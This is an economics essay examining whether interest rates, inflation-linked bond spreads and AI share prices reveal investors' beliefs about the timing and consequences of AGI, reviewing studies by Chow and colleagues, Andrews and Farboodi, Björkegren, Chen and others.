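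Martin and Ross also interpret the recovered probabilities as the beliefs that would lead an investor with a risk aversion of one to put all their wealth into the longest-dated bond. This interpretation holds whether or not anyone actually has those beliefs. Applied to AGI, the method would therefore describe the beliefs of someone who had chosen to own no shares, including AI shares.

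## Long-term interest rates and AI model releases

Recovery requires prices that nobody can observe until AGI arrives. Economists who look for signs of AGI in financial markets have mostly used the price of safe government bonds, which anyone can observe today. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prefer bonds to shares because the price of a safe bond depends only on the stochastic discount factor, while a share price also depends on what the company will pay out.

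A bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in every outcome costs the sum of all the state prices. This sum equals the average of the stochastic discount factor, weighted by real-world probabilities. The bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it to maturity, so the yield falls when the price rises.

Many different beliefs can lead to the same bond price. If AGI has a 30% chance of doubling consumption and risk aversion is 2, as in the earlier example, the bond costs 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.25 = $0.775, ignoring impatience. An investor who never thinks about AGI but is certain that consumption will grow by 13.6% would pay the same, as would one who expects no growth and a 22.5% chance of extinction.

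### The case that low rates mean late AGI

Chow and colleagues published their argument online in January 2023. It starts from a formula known as the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + γ × g,

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth rate of consumption and γ is risk aversion. The last term, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes the chance that they will be dead. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

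A higher risk of extinction raises the interest rate through ρ. Suppose people think humanity has an even chance of dying out next year and otherwise expect the same income as now. Someone who borrows $10 and owes $20 next year then expects to repay $10 on average, so borrowing is attractive at any interest rate below 100%. Chow and colleagues think the rate is useful for forecasting because expected growth raises it too, so an observer does not need to know whether investors expect AI to go well.

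They then put explicit forecasts into a version of the model that allows for uncertainty. Consumption grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. After that, there is an 85% chance that consumption grows by 30% a year and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model's real rate is 2.8%. The table gives the increase in the 30-year rate for different forecasts.

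| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The 45% forecast comes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. It implies a 37% chance that transformative AI will still not have arrived after 30 years. In a calculation with the same inputs, that outcome accounts for almost nine tenths of the bond's price, because a dollar is worth very little after years of 30% growth and nothing after extinction. The price therefore depends mostly on the chance that transformative AI does not arrive, and the share of bad outcomes hardly matters. When Chow and colleagues raise the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100%, the 30-year rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

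The actual US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had averaged 0.7% over the year. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or bonds were badly mispriced. They leaned towards the first explanation, because correcting such a mispricing would be worth about $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone, and professional investors seldom miss an opportunity that large.

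### Do interest rates follow growth?

The argument fails if real interest rates do not respond to expected growth, and several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, attribute those results to poor measurement of real rates. Most researchers had subtracted a statistical estimate of expected inflation, which is hard to get right, from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, with data starting in 1985 at the earliest. Higher real rates were followed by faster GDP growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years.

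They repeated the exercise for 89 countries, estimating real rates by subtracting professional forecasters' long-term inflation forecasts from ordinary yields, and got similar results. They also found that real rates rose when surveys of expected growth rose, and when news about patents improved growth prospects. These findings concern long-term rates; over a business cycle, the relationship can reverse, because a central bank that sets rates too high slows the economy.

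The evidence linking real interest rates to growth is reasonable for ordinary growth but much weaker for anything like AGI. The four-country data contain overlapping periods, as the original post notes, and no real rate in them ever exceeded 5%. A line fitted to those data predicts 2.6% growth from a 10-year real rate of 1.6%, but nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear up to 30% growth.

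Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence for extinction, so they looked at evidence about individuals instead. In Malawi, people whose life expectancy rose because of a new AIDS therapy saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but this does not show that bond traders price in the risk of human extinction.

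### Real rates in late 2026

Long-term rates are no longer low. The US 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The nominal 30-year yield reached 5.66% on 5 October and was 5.30% on 23 November (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). Chinn (2026) finds in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in 10-year yields between late February and September was in real rates, so higher expected inflation explains little of it.

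If beliefs about transformative AI had caused the whole 1.3-point rise in the 10-year real yield since 2022, the model of Chow and colleagues would put the chance of transformative AI at a constant rate of about 1.8% a year, or 17% within ten years. This assumes that AI would raise growth to 30% a year. If it raised growth to only 10%, the chance would have to be about 3.1% a year, or 27% within ten years.

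The result also depends on what the rate would have been without AI. In the model, that rate is 2.8%, which would leave almost nothing to attribute to AI. Rachel (2025) puts the natural real rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy, between 0% and 1.2%, and expects it to decline slightly unless new forces such as AI push it up. Using Rachel's figure would leave a gap of at least 1.7 percentage points, though the figure isn't strictly comparable with a 10-year yield, which includes compensation for holding a long bond.

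The rise also has more ordinary explanations. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three statistical models in which higher expected short-term rates account for much of it. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that technology companies had raised $250 billion of debt by early June, and that analysts partly blamed this borrowing for a jump in 30-year yields in May to their highest level since 2007.

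That borrowing is evidence of an AI boom, but it is weak evidence about AGI. A company that competes with the government for savings raises interest rates even if its lenders expect data centres to produce only better software. The 2023 argument was that low rates ruled out early AGI. With real rates near 3%, that argument is weaker, but the higher rates are not good evidence that investors now expect AGI.

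### Low rates and fast growth

Even a very low rate would not have shown that investors thought explosive growth unlikely. As Chow and colleagues briefly note, when growth is uncertain, the interest rate depends on expected growth under risk-neutral probabilities, which give little weight to outcomes in which everyone is rich.

Suppose risk aversion is 2, and AGI would have an 80% chance of doubling consumption and a 20% chance of halving it. The average value of a dollar after AGI is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, the same as without AGI. An investor with these beliefs would pay the same for a safe bond whether they thought AGI was impossible or certain.

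A chance of explosive growth can be hidden in the same way. The table describes investors who think there is some chance that consumption will grow by 30% a year, starting now. It shows the consumption they would have to expect in 30 years if that does not happen, as a multiple of today's level, for the 30-year interest rate to be the same as if growth of 1.8% a year were certain.

| Chance of 30% growth | Consumption in 30 years otherwise (risk aversion 1) | Consumption in 30 years otherwise (risk aversion 2) |
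|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.17 |

An interest rate therefore puts no upper limit below 100% on the probability of explosive growth. Some of the beliefs in the table are strange, since few people would be 99% sure of a boom and expect ruin otherwise. But the 50% row with a risk aversion of 2 isn't strange. It describes someone who gives explosive growth even odds and expects consumption to grow by about 0.6% a year without it.

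Chow and colleagues tested a 20% chance that growth would stop permanently by 2053. In their model, the 30-year rate still rose by 2.1 percentage points, instead of 3.1. But they assumed a risk aversion of 1. Consumption also stays at the level it has reached when growth stops, so the test leaves out the outcomes that would affect the rate most, those in which investors become poorer.

New goods could also keep interest rates low despite fast growth. In the standard model, rich people value an extra dollar less because it buys more of what they already have. If AI led to something people can't buy today, such as an effective treatment for ageing, a dollar might be worth as much after AGI as before, and people would have good reason to save for it. Andrews and Farboodi note that Chow and colleagues accept this in an appendix to the 2026 revision of their paper, citing models by Scanlon (2019)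 and Trammell (2024) in which the variety of goods keeps growing.

### Who sets the price of a bond

The analysis so far treats investors as one person. To the objection that only a small elite might benefit from AI, Chow and colleagues replied that asset prices reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors. If a minority expects to become very rich, its members will want to spend more now and save less, and because they hold so much of the wealth, they will have the most influence on the interest rate.

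In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, AI instead lowers the safe interest rate to near zero, even though it automates most human labour and raises growth from 2% to 11% a year. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract. The Ramsey rule, with the same ρ and γ as above, would give a rate of 12%. The equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. The effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

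In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds gain little from the rise in AI shares, and their labour may lose value, so they expect to consume less in future even though the economy as a whole consumes more. They therefore want to save, which lowers the interest rate.

People who expect their AI shares to make them rich have good reason to borrow from worried workers today, which would push the interest rate back up, as Chow and colleagues predict. For the rate to stay low, something has to limit that borrowing or make the owners cautious too. The result depends on details like these. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that each household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth when AI arrived, and found that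 interest rates rose substantially beforehand.

### Yields around 30 releases

Interest rates respond to much more than AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how they changed around AI news. The July 2026 version of their paper uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and on TIPS, the US government's inflation-protected bonds, from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. They started before the release because outside experts had used some of the models before the public could.

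Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so the windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the effects of releases that were close together. On average, yields at some maturities fell by more than ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

To test whether chance could explain this, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years. A second test kept the real dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days. They also sorted the releases by how forecasts moved on Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. The table gives p-values, corrected for the number of bonds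 tested.

| Releases | Random dates, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted yields, ±15 days | Shifted yields, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The falls in yields are concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner. The evidence for these falls is fairly strong over the shorter window and weaker over the longer one, which contains more unrelated news. Yields still fall when Andrews and Farboodi drop any three releases, although the result is sometimes no longer statistically significant. They also still fall after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news. The main remaining risk is that something else moved yields around the same dates, since 30 dates in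 three years is a small sample.

Yields fell after good news about AI progress but, oddly, did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. The probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 points even around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others. Almost all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, however, because the forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room left to rise.

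### Futures in which money is worthless

Lower yields could mean that investors expect less growth, or that they see a smaller chance of a future in which money is useless, either because humanity is extinct or because everyone already has everything they want. Andrews and Farboodi test for the second explanation by comparing an ordinary Treasury bond with an inflation-protected one (a TIPS) that matures on the same date.

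Suppose investors would pay 60 cents for the ordinary bond and 80 cents for the TIPS if they were sure money would keep its value. If they see a 10% chance of a future in which money has no value, they will pay 54 and 72 cents. If that chance falls to 5%, they will pay 57 and 76 cents. Both prices rise, but their ratio stays at 0.75 because both bonds are worthless in the same future. Any change in the ratio must therefore come from beliefs about futures in which money still has value.

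Around the releases, ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or longer gained value relative to TIPS, and the effect was stronger for longer bonds. Andrews and Farboodi therefore reject the idea that yields moved only because the chance of money becoming worthless fell.

The test is less decisive for real interest rates. Ordinary bonds also rise in value relative to TIPS when investors expect less inflation, and Andrews and Farboodi think this may have happened. If so, lower expected inflation could explain the change in the ratio, and a smaller chance that money will become worthless could still explain the whole fall in TIPS yields.

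### How much less growth, or how much less doom

To put numbers on the two explanations, Andrews and Farboodi use a model with a single representative investor. It concerns forward yields, the rates that today's bond prices imply for lending between two future dates, here from ten years ahead to as much as 20 years ahead. Leaving out growth that has nothing to do with AI, the forward yield is approximately

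ρ + q + γ × μ − ½ × γ² × v × n,

where q is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance), μ is the growth that investors expect from AI, v is their uncertainty about that growth and n is the number of years the loan lasts. Because uncertainty about a permanent growth rate compounds, a rise in v would lower the yields on long loans more than on short ones. A fall in q or μ would lower them all equally.

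They found an equal fall of 0.098 percentage points per release and hardly any change in the slope, and concluded that uncertainty played little part. If lower expected growth explains the whole fall, the average release reduced expected consumption growth by 0.098 points a year with a risk aversion of 1, 0.049 points with 2, and about 0.02 points with 5. If extreme outcomes explain it, the average release reduced their yearly probability by 0.098 points.

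Over 30 releases, these estimates add up to 1.47 points less growth a year, or a 2.93-point fall in the yearly chance of extreme outcomes. The second total is hard to believe because the chance must have been at least 2.93% a year to begin with, which implies at least a 59% chance within 30 years. Since the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, investors who thought the chance was that high would have had to expect shrinking consumption, be very unsure about growth, or care more about the future than the present. The sum makes more sense if other news kept pushing the probability back up between releases. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the assumptions implausible.

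### Open and closed models

Nearly all the releases in their sample are proprietary models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Its sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and rose by 11 to 15 for open ones. When the two kinds were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

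The difference between open and closed releases, 27 to 30 basis points, has much stronger statistical support than the rise after open releases, which in some tests is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Björkegren considered other explanations, including the models' performance, their distance from the best available model and whether their makers were Chinese, but none accounted for the pattern. The change in the Metaculus forecast did not explain it either, which conflicts with the split that Andrews and Farboodi found.

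These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that yields track how soon investors expect AGI. Open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasts of AGI moved by similar amounts around releases of both. The difference is easier to explain by who earns the profits or who needs to borrow. An open model lets many firms build their own systems, and they may need loans to do so, whereas the profits from a closed model go mainly to its maker. Björkegren suggests firms' investment as one of several possible explanations, and cautions that the release dates might coincide with other market movements.

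### Higher saving or safer government debt

Several economists, including Maresca with his wealth shift, have proposed explanations in which yields fall because investors expect more growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a model by Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from AI shares go mostly to wealthy households, who save a larger part of their income. Their extra saving lowers interest rates. Unlike Maresca's model, Caballero's doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer.

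Both explanations require shareholders to gain from AI news. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved around AI model releases as they would have around random dates. Share prices are so volatile that this is only weak evidence against either explanation.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes government debt safer. Tax revenue rises slightly faster than GDP because growth moves people into higher tax brackets, while spending on programmes such as Medicare depends mainly on the number of old people. Using the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, they calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points.

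The 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days around 17 AI model releases. By one calculation, that corresponds to roughly 0.01 percentage points more growth a year. Under the representative-investor model, a similar fall corresponds to 0.049 percentage points less growth, so the two interpretations differ on whether the releases were good news for growth.

Kung, Lustig and Paron also expect uncertainty about growth to help bondholders, because an extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%, while a point less would lower it by 87%. They name tax cuts as the main risk to their argument, because Congress gave away the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

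Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that investors thought the government had become less likely to default. The price of credit default swaps, which insure against an American default, mostly did not change around the releases. These swaps don't cover losses from inflation, which is a more likely way than default for the United States to reduce the real value of its debts. But lower expected inflation can't explain the whole fall in yields, since yields also fell on TIPS, which protect their owners against inflation.

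Part of the fall may be unrelated to expected interest rates. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the bond fund manager PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall to the term premium, the extra yield that investors require for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. The term premium falls when investors see long bonds as better protection against bad outcomes. Investors who buy them for that reason may be worried about AI, or may just be hedging large holdings of AI shares.

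## AI share prices as insurance against AGI

Suppose two investors agree on how likely AGI is and on what an AI company would earn from it. One thinks AGI would take their job, and the other thinks it would make them rich. The first should be willing to pay more for the company's shares, because the dividends would arrive when they needed the money most. A high price for AI shares can therefore reflect fear of AGI as well as confidence in it.

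Displacement risk is the danger that new technology poses to existing workers and owners. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) models an economy in which innovation cuts the profits of existing firms and erodes the value of older workers' skills. Many of the gains go to the founders of new firms, which today's investors cannot buy into because they do not exist yet. An earlier version, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (2009), concludes that firms able to profit from innovation have a "hedging value", so investors accept a lower return on their shares.

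### Uneven gains and the value of a dollar

Displacement can make a dollar more valuable even if the economy as a whole loses nothing. Suppose 100 households have equal consumption and a risk aversion of 4, and a new technology moves 5% of the consumption of each of 99 households to the last one. An extra dollar is then worth 0.95⁻⁴ = 1.23 times as much to each loser and almost nothing to the winner, whose consumption is now about six times as high. The average across all 100 is 1.22. Before the households know who will win, each would pay 22% more for a dollar in this outcome than for one in an equally likely outcome where nothing changes.

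In *Drifting apart*, Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) looked for this effect in American share prices. Dividends per share of the S&P 500 grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than all dividends in the economy, largely because new companies kept taking a part of the total. They used movements in this gap to measure how much new companies were displacing existing ones, and sorted companies by how their shares responded. The tenth of companies that did best when displacement rose earned about 3.5% a year less than the tenth that did worst. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that investors accept lower returns for this kind of insurance. It concerns the ordinary arrival of new firms, a much smaller shock than AGI.

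### A singularity that halves the household's share

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applies the idea to AI. In the model, a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity, has a small chance of happening each year. When it happens, total consumption rises by 50% but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The rest of consumption goes to "AI owners", who hold founders' stakes and other private AI capital that the household cannot buy.

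The household can buy two kinds of listed shares. AI shares pay 15% of all dividends at first. A singularity moves a fifth of the other companies' portion to AI shares, raising theirs to 32%. Because total dividends also grow by half, dividends on AI shares become 3.2 times as large and those on other shares 1.2 times as large.

With a risk aversion of 4, the household values a dollar after a singularity 0.75⁻⁴ = 3.16 times as much as a dollar without one. AI shares also pay about three times as much after a singularity, so they are a partial hedge, and the household bids up their price.

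The model measures that price by the price-dividend ratio, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend:

price / dividend = A / (1 − A),

where

A = β × (1 + g)¹⁻ᵞ × [(1 − p) + p × (1 − ξ) × m × Γ].

A is what the household would pay today for next year's dividend, as a fraction of this year's dividend. A dividend two years away is worth A², so all future dividends together are worth A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A / (1 − A). The part before the brackets covers ordinary years, with a discount factor β of 0.96 and consumption growth g of 2%. Inside the brackets, p is the yearly chance of a singularity and ξ (xi) is the chance that a singularity kills everyone, in which case shares pay nothing. The last two terms are m, the value of a dollar after a singularity that people survive (3.16), and Γ (gamma), the factor by which the share's dividends grow (3.2 for AI shares and 1.2 for others).

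With no chance of a singularity, A is 0.905 and both kinds of share trade at 9.5 times dividends. With a 1% chance and no extinction risk, the bracket for other shares is 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2 = 1.028. This raises A to 0.930 and their price-dividend ratio to 13.3. A small change in A has a large effect on the ratio because it applies to every future year.

For AI shares the bracket is 0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 3.2 = 1.091, so A is 0.987 and the ratio is 76. This is far too high because, in the formula, their dividends more than triple at every singularity, which can happen only once. The second singularity would raise their portion of dividends from 32% to 46%, and later ones would add less and less. Chen therefore solves the model numerically for AI shares.

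| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | Ratio | Ratio if a fifth of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% chance of a singularity per year is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends. Extinction risk narrows the gap because no insurance pays out after an extinction. It also makes it hard to tell from share prices whether investors expect a fifth of singularities to kill everyone or none. If the annual chance of a singularity is 1% and a fifth of singularities cause extinction, the price-dividend ratio is 20.5 for AI shares and 12.0 for others. If the chance is 0.8% and there is no risk of extinction,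 the ratios are 21.2 and 12.3.

### How far to trust the numbers

AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen supplied a specification and a set of tests, and agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted, checked and revised the paper in a loop. Chen then corrected a few errors by hand. According to the human-written preface, Proposition 3, on when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written, and the agents assigned to find such flaws missed it. The valuation results do not depend on that proposition, and solving the pricing equation separately gives the same values, 26.5 and 13.3, for a 1% chance.

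The choice of parameters is a bigger weakness. With a 1% chance of a singularity, the parameters imply a safe real interest rate of about 10%, compared with a US 10-year real yield of 2.9% in early December 2026. If the household did not discount the future at all, the model's interest rate would fall to about 6%, but the same 1% chance would make AI shares 3.7 times as expensive as other shares, rather than twice as expensive.

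Chen compares the results with the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Chen concedes that the comparison is loose, because the Nasdaq includes many companies outside AI and part of its rise reflects growth in earnings. The model also leaves out the obvious reason to pay more for AI shares, which is that their profits may grow faster even without a singularity. If investors expected AI dividends to grow by 12% a year for ten years and by 2% after that, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares would be 1.95 times that of other shares, even with no chance of a singularity.

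### If AGI makes shareholders richer

The hedge depends on the household losing from AGI. The table varies only what happens to the household's consumption and keeps the rest of the model, including the dividends, the same. The first row is Chen's case. The other rows and the last column come from solving the same equation with different inputs.

| Household's consumption after a singularity | Value of a dollar then | AI shares, 1% chance | Other shares, 1% chance | Ratio | Yearly chance that gives a ratio of 2 |
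|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 3.16 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1% |
| Stays the same | 1 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 | 4% |
| Rises by 50% | 0.20 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 1.04 | 65% |

Someone who saw a ratio of 2 and ignored the effect of AGI on investors' lives would use the middle row and infer a 4% yearly chance. That estimate would be four times too high if investors feared displacement, and far too low if they expected to share fully in the growth.

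In the last row, a singularity makes AI dividends 3.2 times as large, but a dollar is then worth only a fifth as much to investors, so the dividends are worth about 0.63 times as much as in an ordinary year. Investors will therefore pay less for AI shares if they think a singularity is more likely. With a 1% chance of a singularity, the shares trade at 9.1 times dividends, compared with 9.5 if AGI were impossible.

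The 65% figure is unrealistic because it implies a singularity in most years, and AI shares would trade at less than twice their dividends, which is inconsistent with their actual prices. Those prices are still consistent with milder cases, in which investors expect to gain from AGI and so demand a higher return on shares that do best when investors are already rich. Share prices would then understate the probability of AGI.

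Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) also suggests that the equity premium should rise, but for a different reason. A few technology companies have driven much of the S&P 500's rise, so anyone who owns the index has made a large bet on AI, and investors will look for safety. The post adds that AI also threatens people's earnings from work, and that the two risks may partly offset each other, as in the hedge in Chen's model.

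### Whose consumption sets the price

The price of AI shares depends on the prospects of people who own many of them or could buy many, so people who own no shares and cannot afford any have no direct influence on it.

The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of the shares that households hold. These people have savings and often property, so losing a salary would hurt them less than it would hurt most workers, and many would gain from higher profits. Even well-paid workers may not own much. Allianz's *Invest in your future*, which covers Europe, found that educated workers exposed to AI still have "a lot of catching up to do" in return-seeking investments.

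By Chen's numbers, few households could afford to insure themselves with AI shares. Suppose a household spends $100,000 a year and would lose $25,000 of it in a singularity. AI dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, so to make up the loss from dividends alone, the household would need additional AI shares that now pay about $11,400 a year. At 26.5 times dividends, those shares would cost about $300,000, or three years' spending. The people most exposed to displacement usually can't afford that, and wealthier people usually have less need of the insurance.

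A trade between households and AI owners would also reduce the premium. In Chen's numerical examples, the household starts with 70% of consumption and the owners with the other 30%. After a singularity the owners consume 3.25 times as much, so a dollar is worth less than a hundredth of its previous value to them. If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening next year, a contract that pays $1 if it happens would be worth almost 3 cents to the household and less than a hundredth of a cent to the owners, so the owners should be eager to sell it. Chen rules this out by assuming that the owners do not set the prices of public shares.

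That assumption is reasonable for founders of companies that do not exist yet, because they have nothing to sell today. It is less convincing for current owners of AI companies, who could sell part of their stakes to the public. Each private AI company that lists its shares gives households another way to hedge and weakens Chen's mechanism. Maresca's model of falling interest rates similarly requires a limit on borrowing by people who expect AI to make them rich.

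Caballero (2025), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, makes nearly the opposite assumption about who sets prices. Workers spend their wages and own no assets, while capitalists own all the capital and set its price. AI shifts income towards capitalists, so the people who price AI capital gain from AI. When AI capital is expensive in this model, it is because capitalists overestimate its returns, and the price falls once they learn from experience. Fear of AI does not affect the price, because the workers who might feel it do not trade.

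### Do investors hold AI shares as a hedge?

There is little direct evidence that people buy AI shares as insurance against AGI. Axios' *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (2025) reports that several sources joked that people should invest "as a hedge against their own livelihoods". The jokes show that the idea is familiar on Wall Street, but they are not evidence that many people act on it.

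Surveys of workers suggest that they are not buying AI shares as insurance. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) questioned a representative panel of about 1,300 American household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Fear of losing a job to AI grew sharply over that year, but more workers also expected to save less. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* explains that people who expect to lose income have a reason to save more, if they can afford to. The rising cost of living may be stopping them. If worried workers are not saving at all, they are not pushing up the price of AI shares.

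Those who do invest seem mostly hopeful about AI. In JUST Capital's *Wave 2 AI Report* (2026), 94% of investors expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, against 66% of the public. Some of these investors may still fear for their own income and hold AI shares as a hedge, but the survey fits better with people buying the shares because they expect to profit. For some of the largest holders, AI shares are the reverse of insurance. Fortune (2026) describes young employees of AI companies whose salaries, careers and shares all depend on the same boom, so they could lose their jobs and savings in the same slump.

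In Chen's model, investors accept lower returns on AI shares in years without a singularity because the shares are a hedge against one. With a 1% chance of a singularity, AI shares return 5.8% in a year without one, and other shares return 9.7%. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found the opposite in recent data. They measured worldwide AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. The data covered 380 trillion tokens, the units of text that language models process. They sorted companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use. From January 2024 to April 2026, the fifth of companies with the strongest link outperformed the fifth with the weakest by 0.6 percentage points a week, or about 31 points a year.

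The result held after adjustments for technology shares, semiconductor companies and public interest in AI. It is hard to explain as insurance, whose steady cost should lower these companies' returns. But 28 months is a short period, and Borri and colleagues note that investors may have been revising their views of which companies AI would help. A rise in fear could also produce such returns for a while. In Chen's model, if the feared chance of a singularity rose from 0.5% to 1% a year, the price of AI shares would jump by 71% and that of other shares by 20%. The companies in the study also differ from Chen's AI shares, since the link was strongest in retail. The returns are therefore consistent with a boom driven by either hope or growing alarm.

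### Forecasting timelines from share prices

Some forecasters have tried to infer expectations of transformative AI from the value of companies such as Alphabet or the chipmaker TSMC. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call this "simply futile" in an appendix to their 2023 essay on interest rates.

Their main reason is that AI which destroys humanity would make every share worthless, so share prices reflect only the good outcomes. Another is that faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them, which have opposite effects on share prices. In the standard model with steady growth, the price-dividend ratio is 1 / [ρ + (γ − 1) × g], in the symbols of the Ramsey rule. With ρ at 1% and a risk aversion of 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would cut the ratio from 33 to about 3. With a risk aversion of 1 it would stay at 100, and below 1 higher growth would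 raise it. (The appendix states this condition the wrong way round.) A forecaster would therefore need to know risk aversion even to tell whether good news about AGI should push the whole market up or down.

Relative prices only partly avoid this problem. A commenter on the appendix suggested using them, arguing that semiconductor shares should rise compared with the rest of the market if investors began to expect transformative AI, whatever happened to interest rates. Dividing one price by another removes much of the effect of a shared discount rate. But the ratios in the table above are relative prices too, and for the same 1% chance of AGI and the same dividends, they range from 1.04 to 2.0 depending on whether AGI would make the household richer or poorer.

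Nobody knows who would capture the profits, either. Chow and colleagues point out that OpenAI had capped its investors' returns and that a government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI. Competition could also pass the gains to customers or to firms founded later. Acadian's *AI and the stock market* argues that growth from investment in new firms does not benefit the shareholders of old ones. It notes that the companies Goldman Sachs considers most at risk from AI, such as payroll and IT services firms, have lost half their value since 2021. But most of the finance experts surveyed by the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center in *A New Kind of AI Worry* were unconvinced that an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the value of firms with many white-collar staff.

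Another gap is that some AI companies are private. Chow and colleagues note that if investors expected OpenAI alone to build transformative AI within a year, share indexes would not reflect it, because the public could not buy OpenAI's shares. Investors can get some exposure through partners such as Microsoft, which announced a large investment in OpenAI in January 2023. One commenter had estimated that the deal might be worth as much as 60% of Microsoft's value, though another objected that the estimate treated revenue spread over many years as if it came every year. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% on the announcement, no more than on an ordinary day. That could mean investors expected little from OpenAI, or that they already knew about the deal.

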